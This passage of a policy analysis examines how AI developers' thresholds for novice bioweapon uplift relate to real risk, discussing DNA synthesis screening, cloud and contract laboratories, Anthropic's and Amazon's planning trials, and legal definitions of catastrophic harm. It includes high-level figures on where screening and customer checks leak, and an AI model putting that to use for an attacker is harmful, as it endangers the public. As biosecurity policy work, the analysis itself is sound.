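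The other classes differ even more from this case. Presidents are far better protected than the public is from disease, and the heists are a selection of sophisticated crimes by well-resourced thieves. The forecasts concern the right material, but the survey asked about any science graduate, including the great majority who would fail in the laboratory. The experts' median estimate was 10% even without mandatory screening, but a large cluster gave much higher answers, some citing private tests of suppliers.

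Righetti concludes that about 20% of novices in general would succeed at the practical stages (range 10% to 60%), and raises this to 50% for those able to do the laboratory work. The study's tables use 26%, which includes little of that increase. With AI at the threshold, a rate of 50% instead of 26% would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.14% to about 2%. The tables' full range for novices, 10% to 70%, gives a yearly chance of 0.6% to 2.6%.

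That range is small compared with the hundredfold uncertainty about attempts. But the operational rate also affects which group a trigger should describe. If biologists' rate stays at 67%, science graduates carry out more attacks than biologists at the threshold only if the graduates' rate is above about 9%. At 1%, graduates would account for a tenth of the attacks and biologists for nearly nine-tenths, so a trigger based on novices would make little sense. Most of Righetti's reference classes suggest a rate above 9%, though the forecasts about DNA would cast doubt on this if they applied to people with laboratory skill.

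### The same model in a different world

All these obstacles can change while an AI model stays the same. The table puts three sets of operational success rates into Righetti's model. The middle column contains Righetti's rates, and the other two are invented.

| | Stricter screening | Righetti's values | Easier access to laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational success, both less-trained groups | 5% | 26% | 50% |
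| Operational success, biologists | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, without AI | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| **With AI at the threshold** | **0.35%** | **1.14%** | **2.01%** |

The laboratory help is the same in all three columns, but it adds about a quarter of a percentage point a year in the first and 1.8 points in the third, about seven times as much. A government willing to accept an extra half a point would find the threshold stricter than necessary in the first case and too lax in the other two.

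OpenAI's fixed baseline specifies the tools people had in 2021, but not how carefully DNA suppliers checked orders that year. Google DeepMind's level refers to the risk of an attack, so it should change as such obstacles change, if its assessors keep track of them. Anthropic's wording is less clear. Better screening of DNA orders could mean that a model no longer "significantly" helps anyone obtain and deploy a weapon, even though its laboratory advice is as good as before.

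Anterola and colleagues regard the protection that physical obstacles provide as temporary and want it monitored. Their proposed common trigger would be met only if AI substantially raised attackers' success at the stages that now hold them back. Further gains in planning, where models already do very well, wouldn't count.

### Who has to screen DNA orders?

DNA synthesis is the clearest example of an obstacle that governments can strengthen. Companies make DNA to order and can screen each order by checking the sequence and the customer before shipping. Sandbrink argued in 2023 that mandatory screening would be a very effective barrier between a digital design and a physical agent, provided that screening tools improved along with AI's ability to design biological agents.

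It is hard to judge how well voluntary screening has worked. The members of the main industry consortium reportedly supply 80% of the world's commercial capacity, but that figure is close to a guess. In one test that Righetti cites, 36 of 38 companies shipped material that researchers considered dangerous. The consortium replied that many of its members had flagged the order and sent it only because the customer was a trusted biosecurity organisation. If so, the test is weak evidence of how companies would treat an unknown customer.

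The United States has linked screening to research funding since 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department, recipients of federal life-sciences money had to buy from suppliers that met the framework's requirements. In May 2025, the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026 and will take full effect in October 2027, so it offers little protection against models already on the market.

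NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes new rules that require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

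These rules bind the people who least resemble the novice in the developers' triggers. A graduate working alone with private money has no federal grant to lose, so they face the new barrier only if suppliers choose to screen everyone, which NTI says nothing requires them to do. Righetti made a similar point about the 2024 framework: if the number of suppliers that don't comply fell from ten to two, an attacker could still buy from one of those two.

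*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, includes other specialists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to carry it out. Kevin Esvelt, the biologist whose count of skilled people Righetti used, hoped that suppliers would screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use, and that there are ways to alter DNA without ordering any. She would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the risk formula, those measures reduce the chance of escalation and the severity of an epidemic, but do not change the chance of operational success.

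Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the funding gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, regardless of the buyer, and to pass it early in the session that starts in January 2027. The heads of the major AI laboratories have also supported an open letter, reposted by HEAL Security, urging US legislators to require screening and record-keeping.

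Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024, but it is voluntary. Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the government planned tighter controls on the use of AI in gene-synthesis technology. The European Commission's Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025, would legally require checks on high-risk orders, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it first.

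American rules may affect foreign suppliers before those plans do. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that, even without a treaty, these suppliers may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. This would work best on companies that sell to American universities and would hardly affect those that don't.

Even successful screening would let some dangerous orders through. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% refers only to suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random from the whole market would stop a dangerous order about 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers were lax would succeed much more often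 than one who chose at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and company disclosures to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax.

### Robots and hired laboratories

Automation could weaken the physical obstacles. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which OpenAI's o4-mini-high model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. Anterola and colleagues cite LabOS, a system that links AI models to smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work as it happens. Neither system carried out an attack from start to finish, and someone still had to own the equipment and keep it supplied. But each moved part of a physical stage into software, where a better model can help.

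Outsourcing would remove most of a novice's need for manual skill. Contract research companies do experiments for paying customers, and cloud laboratories let customers run automated equipment remotely. For a novice who could hire one, the main obstacle would become the company's checks on its customers.

Hiring a laboratory could raise the overall success rate even if those checks stopped most harmful requests. In Righetti's model without AI, 1% of science graduates who try succeed in the laboratory and 26% of those get past the practical obstacles, for an overall success rate of 0.26%. Suppose a hired laboratory could do the work 60% of the time, its checks stopped 95% of harmful requests, and half of those who obtained the agent could release it. The overall rate would be 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.5%, nearly six times as high. The checks would have to stop about 99% of harmful requests to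 keep the rate at 0.26%.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) recommends that contract laboratories sequence every sample a customer sends and compare it with an up-to-date database of hazards, ideally the one that DNA suppliers use. The laboratories would then not have to trust the customer's description.

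## What must a test result be taken to mean for a real attack?

Developers can't ask novices to attempt a real attack with a model's help, so they use safer tests, each with a pass mark, to judge whether a model has met a trigger. Choosing a pass mark means assuming that a certain score corresponds to a certain amount of danger outside the test. This assumption is easiest to examine in a trial of attack planning that Anthropic ran in 2025, because the company published the scores, the cut-offs and a little of the reasoning. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

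### Two days to write a plan

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They did no laboratory work. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

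| | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and every participant still made at least one critical error, meaning one that would make a real attempt fail. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 4 anyway. Most of its tests are designed to rule out a dangerous capability, so it treats an uncertain result as a reason for caution, and 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out.

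The doubt was justified, because a trial this small can't distinguish a ratio of 2.5 from one of 2.8. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% range for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6.

The result also depended on the marking scheme. In an earlier trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a ratio of about 2.1. Under Deloitte's updated scheme, the same model's ratio was 1.53, but Anthropic kept the cut-off at 2.8. If the old scheme had raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion, that ratio would have been about 3.5, well above the cut-off.

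### Where the cut-offs came from

Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reports the model's safety tests, described two kinds of pass mark. Anthropic had registered the first kind before the trial. An average score of 80% with Claude's help would indicate the capability in the novice trigger, and a score below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. The second kind was the pair of ratios, which came from "further threat analysis". According to that analysis, a fivefold uplift in a "real-world" trial would bring significant additional risk, while an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable.

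The ratios were meant for a more realistic trial than the one Anthropic ran, which tested written plans. Anthropic used similar figures to be conservative. A written plan leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence, so Anthropic expected a model to reach the cut-off in the trial before it did in a real attack.

Neither system card includes the threat analysis, so readers can't tell how many attackers Anthropic assumed, how often it assumed they would try, or how much added risk it considered acceptable. Anthropic says in both cards that its best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift rely on a "probabilistic model". This is the clearest public sign that Anthropic had at least part of a numerical risk model behind its trigger, but it never put the numbers in the policy. A commenter in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*,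 a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked why the policy left the exact threshold undefined when the system card had figures for it.

The two kinds of pass mark, one for scores and one for the uplift ratio, can also lead to different conclusions. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants averaged 50% and Anthropic's own employees 57%. Neither average was below the 50% mark, so the scores alone didn't rule the capability out, but the uplift ratio of 2.1 did.

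### Why a plan score isn't a chance of success

Graders give a plan marks for each correct part, but one mistake can make a real attack fail. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trials, one Anthropic employee scored 91% with the model's help, yet no participant produced a convincing plan without critical errors.

A ratio of scores can correspond to almost any ratio of success rates. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and a person's chance of getting each one right equals the average plan score. At 25%, the chance of getting all five right is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. At 63%, it is about 10%. The score rises about 2.5-fold and the chance of success about a hundredfold. Now suppose every plan contains the same fatal mistake, with or without Claude, and nobody notices it. The scores could still be 25% and 63%, but the chance of success would be zero in both groups.

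The critical errors Anthropic reported suggest that the second case applies to anyone who follows such a plan exactly. But a real attacker could spend months finding and correcting them.

This also weakens the argument that the cut-offs are conservative. If nine in ten people in both groups fail to get materials, everyone's chance of success falls, but the ratio between the groups stays the same. And when success requires several successive steps, as in the first example, the ratio of success rates can be much larger than the ratio of scores.

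Still, the evidence so far suggests that models help more with written and computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a study by Arora and colleagues in which novices using several leading models, including Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, became 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done at a computer. In Active Site's laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, a slightly smaller share of people finished the core tasks with AI than without it. For this generation of models, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it was therefore about 4.2 on computer tasks, 2.5 on written plans and 0.8 in the laboratory, although the last figure is very imprecise.

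Another defect of ratios is that they are capped. Nobody can score more than 100%, so the highest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control group's score. With a control score of 25%, the maximum is 4, so even a model that gave everyone a perfect plan could not have reached Anthropic's upper cut-off of 5.

For Opus 4, Anthropic added an alternative upper cut-off, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was out of reach too, because the control group's score left room for a gain of only 75 points. It may instead mean a score of 80%, like the cut-off for the earlier trial. That would be 3.2 times the control group's score, far below the ratio of 5 in the other version, so the two versions would represent quite different levels of help.

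The lower cut-off, 2.8, has the same problem. In this trial it required a score of 70%, seven percentage points more than Opus 4's users achieved. If the control group had scored 36% or more, no model could have exceeded the cut-off. If a developer kept the same cut-off while control groups improved, eventually no model could fail the test.

### Putting the cut-offs into a risk model

Righetti's model gives only a rough illustration of what the cut-offs would mean if they applied to success in the laboratory. Anthropic's own model is private, and by "total uplift" the company may mean uplift across the whole attack, not just the laboratory stage.

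Without further help from AI, Righetti assumes that 1% of STEM graduates who try would succeed in the laboratory. Their attacks make up 0.00156 of the 0.0081 expected each year, and a fifth of attacks start an epidemic. If their success rate rose 2.8 times and nothing else changed, the annual chance of an epidemic would be:

**0.2 × (0.0081 + 1.8 × 0.00156) ≈ 0.22%**

The factor is 1.8 because the original attacks are already in the total. The table shows the other cases. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that 5% of graduates succeed without AI, which is the top of the range that experts gave for novices.

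| Change in laboratory success | Annual chance, if 1% of graduates succeed without AI | If 5% succeed without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16% | 0.29% |
| Graduates only, 2.8 times | 0.22% | 0.57% |
| Graduates only, 5 times | 0.29% | 0.91% |
| Every group, 2.8 times | 0.45% | 0.80% |

A 2.8-fold uplift raises the total risk by about a third if only graduates benefit, because biologists cause most of the attacks in the model and their success rate doesn't change. If every group benefits equally, the total risk rises 2.8-fold. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the first case adds about 1,400 expected deaths a year and the second about 7,300. Anyone who calls a 2.8-fold uplift acceptable has to accept one of these increases or reject some of the model's values.

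The same uplift also adds five times as much risk if 5% of graduates succeed without AI instead of 1%. Righetti's threshold avoids this problem because it is a gain of ten percentage points. That gain is an elevenfold uplift from a starting rate of 1%, more than twice Anthropic's upper cut-off, but only a threefold uplift from 5%.

### Better than what?

A ratio also depends on what the control group may use. Suppose that people with a new model score 70% on a plan, and compare them with three control groups (all the scores are invented):

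| Control group's tools | Control score | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 20% | 3.5 times |
| AI of 2023 | 25% | 2.8 times |
| Today's internet and AI | 50% | 1.4 times |

By Anthropic's lower cut-off, the same model would be too risky in the first row, just acceptable in the second and apparently harmless in the third. No model could reach the cut-off in the third row, because the highest possible ratio there is 2.

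Developers have chosen different baselines from the table. OpenAI's framework uses the tools available in 2021. In its 2025 system cards, Anthropic measured success against the tools available in 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* quotes Meta's baseline as "textbooks, internet, existing AI", which is closest to the third row. Even if both companies ran perfect trials, Meta could find that a model gives little uplift when OpenAI would find that it gives a lot.

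Anthropic's control group had the internet but apparently no chatbot, so it didn't quite match the stated baseline, because chatbots were widely available in 2023. Anthropic explained in September 2025 that it wanted to compare AI with "the most easily accessible alternative", the internet. The mismatch probably made little difference because, as Anthropic pointed out, a similarly designed 2023 experiment found no significant difference between attack plans written with that year's models and plans written with the internet alone.

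By 2025, the most accessible alternative to Claude was arguably another company's chatbot. To measure what one more release would add, the control group should have that chatbot. An older baseline is better for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what novices can do, which is closer to the danger the triggers describe.

Old baselines become harder to recreate every year. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and participants bring skills and habits they have learned from chatbots. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that experts also saw problems in biology itself, where uncertain data, variation between settings and the role of tacit knowledge make it harder to set a credible baseline and track change over time.

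### Amazon's trial with four kinds of weapon

The largest planning trial so far had 527 participants and covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights ran it on an Amazon model before the model's release and published it in July 2026 as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*. They wanted to replace vague phrases such as "significantly help" with criteria that a study can test separately: who counts as a non-expert, which attacks count, and how much better the plans must become.

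Amazon's non-experts are less trained than Anthropic's novices. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have a degree in it. For nuclear weapons, they needed no courses and could have taken at most two. A biology graduate counts as a novice under Anthropic's threshold but was not eligible for Amazon's biological trial.

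The researchers excluded people with more training because they "already possess sufficient knowledge" to plan or carry out an attack. That is hard to reconcile with Righetti's estimates, in which 99% of STEM graduates and 80% of biologists fail in the laboratory. The exclusion may also have hidden some uplift, since Chan and colleagues suggested that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do.

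Each participant played an attacker with a given target and budget. In every scenario except the nuclear one, the attacker was a lone actor with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. Some participants wrote a plan with the model's help from the start. Others used only a search engine, and about half of these returned for a second day to revise their plan with the model. The trial could therefore measure help with creating a plan separately from help with revising one. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

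An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. The study also checked whether the model's instructions reached the level of an experienced teacher with a PhD, and whether the plans were likely enough to work. The table gives the main results, with the study's pass marks for the last two columns in brackets.

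| Weapon | Material uplift | Instructions rated expert-level | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | not assessed |

(For nuclear weapons, "delivering" means obtaining and smuggling the material.)

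Only radiological weapons met every criterion. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help the trial had revealed and updated its content filters, and a repeat of the test no longer showed material uplift. Anthropic's current triggers don't cover radiological weapons because Anthropic considers getting the materials the main obstacle. Both positions could be right, since a model may greatly improve a plan without making the materials easier to get.

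The differences between weapons are also a reason not to use biology as a guide to other weapons, though OpenAI uses it that way for chemical weapons. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level more than three times as often in chemistry as in biology. Anthropic also ran no chemical tests of its own for Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American government institutes.

The pass marks in brackets come mostly from past plots. Of 89 biological plots in which people apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to its use, so the mark for biological delivery is 26%. Three of 42 radiological plots led to use, so the mark for radiological delivery is 7%. The test is therefore easiest to pass where past attackers did worst. The radiological plans would have failed by a wide margin if the chemical mark of 55% had applied to them.

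The marks for mass casualties required more guesswork. No biological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers used the four that caused at least ten, which gave a mark of 4%. The graders also disagreed widely about the biological plans' chance of causing mass casualties. Technical experts put it at 2.6%, and experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, although the average, about 11%, would have been well above the 4% mark.

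These percentages describe plans written with the model, without subtracting what people could do alone. A plan might pass the threshold even if the model had contributed nothing, which is why the study also requires material uplift. Unlike the other policies the study compares, Amazon's own policy requires that a model help people make and deploy a CBRN weapon *reliably*, so the study needed some test of the final chance of success.

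Amazon finds uplift only if the evidence for it is strong, whereas Anthropic wanted strong evidence that uplift was absent. But Amazon requires a much smaller improvement. Its minimum is a tenth of the scale, which would raise a control score from 25% to 35%, an uplift of 1.4 times. The gain with Opus 4 was 38 points, nearly four times Amazon's minimum, yet it fell below Anthropic's lower cut-off. A developer could therefore reach either verdict on the same plans, depending on which rule it chose.

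### Anthropic's newer models

In its February risk report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it is hard to infer real danger from strong test results. It doesn't know enough about the skills and other characteristics of likely attackers. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters. And it has to test safer tasks in place of the dangerous ones. Anthropic could not say how much Claude would help someone carry out a complex project over several months.

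By then Anthropic had stopped running the planning trial routinely on its best models. The report's results table uses Opus 4's score to represent Opus 4.6, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* lists no trial with human participants among its biological tests. Anthropic instead compares models on automated tests. It applies the stronger protections to any model that is about as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those protections.

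Later releases followed the same logic. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with Claude Fable 5 and found it no more capable overall. Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the chemical and biological abilities in the novice trigger.

This is a sensible way to decide which models get the protections, because it doesn't require proof that a model has crossed the threshold. But it provides little information about how far past the threshold a model is. Automated tests are a poor way to measure that, since many have become too easy for current models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already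 beaten the experts' average on a virology test when Anthropic judged it to be well short of the threshold, so beating experts on that test wasn't enough to show that a model could help a novice build a weapon.

Anthropic has since returned to human trials at least once. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the control group in a newer virology trial averaged 27%, and the group using Mythos Preview as an agent averaged 68%. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as Opus 4's a year earlier. The trials differ, so the similar ratios don't show that progress stopped. With a control score of 27%, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 3.7.

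The number of critical errors may be more informative. People who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. If these errors occurred independently and at random, about 1 plan in 74 would have none with the newer model, compared with 1 in 735 with the older one, a tenfold increase. In practice, some people probably make many errors and others few, so the true change could be quite different. Anthropic could show the actual change by publishing the share of plans that had no critical errors.

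## How much harm does "catastrophic" stand for?

A planning trial can show that a model makes an attack more likely to succeed, but not how many people the attack would kill. Anthropic's trigger describes the severity as "catastrophic", and OpenAI's doesn't mention severity. The clearest clues to how much harm the drafters had in mind are definitions elsewhere in their policies and in the laws that now apply to the two companies.

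### From fifty people to millions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI calls this a high bar and says its other safety measures address many smaller harms. The framework's Critical level, one step above the novice trigger, concerns new weapons that could kill millions.

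The legal definitions start much lower. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In an earlier draft that the Assembly analysed, the figure was 100 people. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York made almost the same change to its RAISE Act, from 100 or more casualties to more than 50. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

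The findings that open California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), don't explain the number. The law requires a yearly review of some definitions, such as "frontier model", but not "catastrophic risk". Both states' laws specify how large the harm must be but describe its probability only as "material".

OpenAI now uses both standards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal obligations, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths. The novice trigger has the same wording there as in the Preparedness Framework, where the harm must be at least forty times larger. If smaller attacks count, more weapons and more attackers count too, so one would expect the trigger to come earlier in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Either the trigger's position doesn't depend on severity, or it is wrong for one of the two documents.

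Anthropic declines to adopt a legal definition of catastrophic risk and handles legal requirements in separate documents. Its policy gives "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. A strict reading would exclude an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, and the novice row would then cover only the worst known weapons.

The dollar figures don't match the casualty figures either. Righetti uses a US government figure of $8.75 million for the value of a life. At that value, California's $1 billion corresponds to about 114 deaths and OpenAI's "hundreds of billions" to at least 23,000, roughly ten times the lowest number that would count as "thousands". The two states also count only property damage, so the output lost in a lockdown might not qualify. Lost output was the larger economic cost of COVID-19, and the estimates that Anthropic collected in its February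 risk report run to trillions of dollars.

### The attempts that each figure would require

The less harm an attack does, the more often people must attempt it to produce the same expected harm. Suppose a regulator is concerned about an expected 100 deaths a year, and one serious attempt in a hundred causes an event of the stated size (both figures are invented).

| Where the figure comes from | Deaths per event | Attempts needed |
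|---|---|---|
| California and New York | 50 | 200 a year |
| OpenAI's severe harm, lowest reading | 2,000 | 5 a year |
| Righetti's minimum for an epidemic | 10,000 | 1 a year |
| OpenAI's Critical level, lowest reading | 2 million | 1 every 200 years |
| COVID-19, Anthropic's benchmark for novel weapons | 20 million | 1 every 2,000 years |

(The figure for COVID-19 is Righetti's estimate of excess deaths over three years. Other estimates are lower.)

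The first and last rows differ by a factor of 400,000. Righetti's values imply about five attempts a year worldwide to make an epidemic virus once AI helps, which is close to the number OpenAI's definition would require. The legal definition would require forty times as many. It might require even more, because an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed no one would qualify. Attempts with chemical weapons and toxins would have to make up most of the difference.

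### Will a release become an epidemic?

Righetti's model is the only public source in this debate that builds a severity estimate step by step. It splits severity into the chance that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people, and the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti gets the first number by multiplying three judgements:

- a 40% chance that any virus already described could cause an epidemic today;
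- a 50% chance that the attacker picks one that could;
- an 80% chance that it then spreads despite quarantines and other countermeasures.

The product is 16%, which Righetti rounds up to 20%, with a range of 10% to 40%. The rounding raises every later result by a quarter. Without it, the yearly chance of an epidemic once AI reaches the threshold would be 0.91% instead of 1.14%. Righetti relied heavily on private conversations for these judgements and published few details because the subject is sensitive, so outsiders can't check them.

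The 40% is a different kind of number from the other two because it expresses Righetti's uncertainty about whether any known virus could start an epidemic. If one could, each release has a 40% chance of becoming an epidemic (0.5 × 0.8), and the yearly chance with AI at the threshold is about 2.3%. If none could, the chance is zero however many people attack. The 0.91% is an average of these two cases, and the true risk isn't close to it in either.

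Experts and superforecasters in the survey by Williams and colleagues were divided in much the same way over whether such a virus exists. Each group's answers clustered around two separate values. Righetti gave the survey little weight, partly because some respondents who were almost certain that one exists pointed to past pandemics, and a strain that caused a pandemic once wouldn't necessarily cause another today.

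### A few epidemics cause most of the deaths

Nobody has deliberately caused an epidemic on this scale, so Righetti estimates the deaths from natural ones. A study by Marani and colleagues of epidemics since 1600 implies an average of 2.2 million deaths for each year an epidemic lasts. Glennerster and colleagues, who used only modern data and left out the possibility of more than a billion deaths, got 1.5 million. Righetti assumes that an epidemic lasts two years, which doubles both figures. A third study, of twentieth-century influenza pandemics, gives about 20 million deaths per pandemic, but it leaves out smaller outbreaks.

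These averages are hard to pin down because epidemic deaths have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extremely large events are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Human height is the opposite case. The tallest person in a crowd of a thousand hardly changes the average, but if the richest person in the world joins the crowd, the average wealth becomes almost entirely theirs. Epidemics behave more like wealth, as an invented set of 1,000 shows:

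| Number of epidemics | Deaths in each | Deaths in total |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100,000 | 80 million |
| 150 | 1 million | 150 million |
| 45 | 10 million | 450 million |
| 5 | 300 million | 1,500 million |

The epidemics kill about 2.2 million people on average, although four in five kill only 100,000. Without the five worst, the average falls to about 680,000. Someone who saw a random hundred of these epidemics would have a 59% chance of missing all five of the worst, and would probably greatly underestimate the average.

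The real estimates show the same pattern. Most of the sources that Righetti compares, apart from the influenza study, give an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million, so more than half of it comes from events larger than any in living memory.

Righetti settles on an average of 2.5 million deaths and a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If severity is lognormal over that range, only about one epidemic in 2,000 kills more than 100 million people, and such epidemics contribute about 3% of the average. This average is in the middle of the estimates that include the worst epidemics, even though the distribution behind it almost excludes them.

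The table shows how much the choice of average matters. It uses Righetti's other values, and the last column divides the deaths by 8 billion people.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Extra deaths a year with AI at the threshold | Added yearly risk per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 3,900 | 0.5 in a million |
| 1.1 million | 10,700 | 1.3 in a million |
| 2.5 million | 24,400 | 3.0 in a million |
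| 4.5 million | 43,800 | 5.5 in a million |

Under the British nuclear standard of one in a million, the risk added by a model at the threshold can be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how one accounts for epidemics larger than any in living memory.

Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, which would lower the toll. But someone trying to kill people is less likely to end up with one of the mildest viruses. The forecasters, especially the specialists, thought a human-caused epidemic with more than 100 million deaths was far less likely than the historical data suggest. Righetti takes this as a possible sign that such a virus is much harder to design than to encounter in nature. If the forecasters are right, the figures in the lower rows of the table are too high for the known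 viruses that the novice trigger covers.

### What past attacks have done

Biological attacks have killed very few people. Counting only deaths, even the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, fall short of California's threshold by a factor of ten.

This record is weak evidence about contagious agents, because hardly anyone has tried to use one. It is better evidence about toxins and anthrax, which make up most of the past cases and don't spread from person to person. An attack with these agents can kill only the people exposed to them, so a larger attack takes more material and effort. A contagious virus can spread beyond the people first exposed, so the number of deaths isn't limited in this way.

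Chemical weapons don't spread between people either. Anthropic notes that they have done extreme damage in the past, but thinks a catastrophe of comparable size would probably take many smaller attacks. Each additional attack gives the police another chance to stop the group. Suppose each attack kills 20 people, and the police have a 5% chance of stopping the group after each one (invented figures). The group has a 90% chance of carrying out the three attacks needed to kill more than 50 people, but a 0.6% chance of completing the hundred needed to kill 2,000. Even the three attacks might not count under the state laws, which require the harm to come from a single incident.

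### Can one trigger cover both?

In Righetti's model, releasing a virus causes an average of 500,000 deaths (20% of 2.5 million). A chemical attack that kills 50 people does a ten-thousandth of that harm. If a developer limited expected deaths, it could tolerate ten thousand times as many of these chemical attacks as virus releases, so no single level of help would be right for both if that help were equally likely to lead to either.

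But in the same model, releasing a virus most likely causes no epidemic. Someone who wanted to prevent the *probable* deaths from an attack might worry more about the chemical weapon.

OpenAI uses biology results to rate chemical abilities too. This is defensible if catastrophic harm starts at thousands of deaths, since few chemical attacks by novices would kill that many people. It is harder to defend under the legal standard of 50, which a single chemical attack could plausibly meet. A model better at chemistry than biology, as Amazon's seemed to be, could be dangerous by the legal definition even if its biology results looked reassuring. The OpenAI document written for the new laws still prioritizes biology.

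The practical case for a single trigger is that, if the same filters can easily block both kinds of request, a developer loses little by switching them all on when the more dangerous kind requires it. The burden falls mainly on chemists with legitimate questions. If a developer did want two triggers, it would do better to divide agents by whether they spread from person to person. Ricin, for example, is a biological weapon by most definitions, but its potential harm is much closer to that of a chemical weapon.

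### Expected deaths or the worst case?

Suppose one model would lead to one attack a year that kills 100 people, and another would add a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of an epidemic that kills 10 million. Both add 100 expected deaths a year. Over fifty years, the first would cause about 5,000 deaths, while the second would have a 99.95% chance of causing none.

The two models are equally bad when measured by expected deaths. This measure has the advantage of counting every life the same, and it lets a government compare AI with other dangers it could spend the money on. But 10 million deaths at once might overwhelm hospitals and bring down governments, causing further deaths that the first model would never cause. A society can also learn from a series of small attacks and improve its defences, but it may not recover from a very large one. OpenAI gives some weight to this by tracking only dangers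 whose harm is immediate or can't be remedied. Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk also suggest a concern with the worst cases.

A policy based only on the worst case doesn't account for how unlikely that case is. Someone can imagine a route from almost any advance in biology to a pandemic, so the policy would restrict nearly everything.

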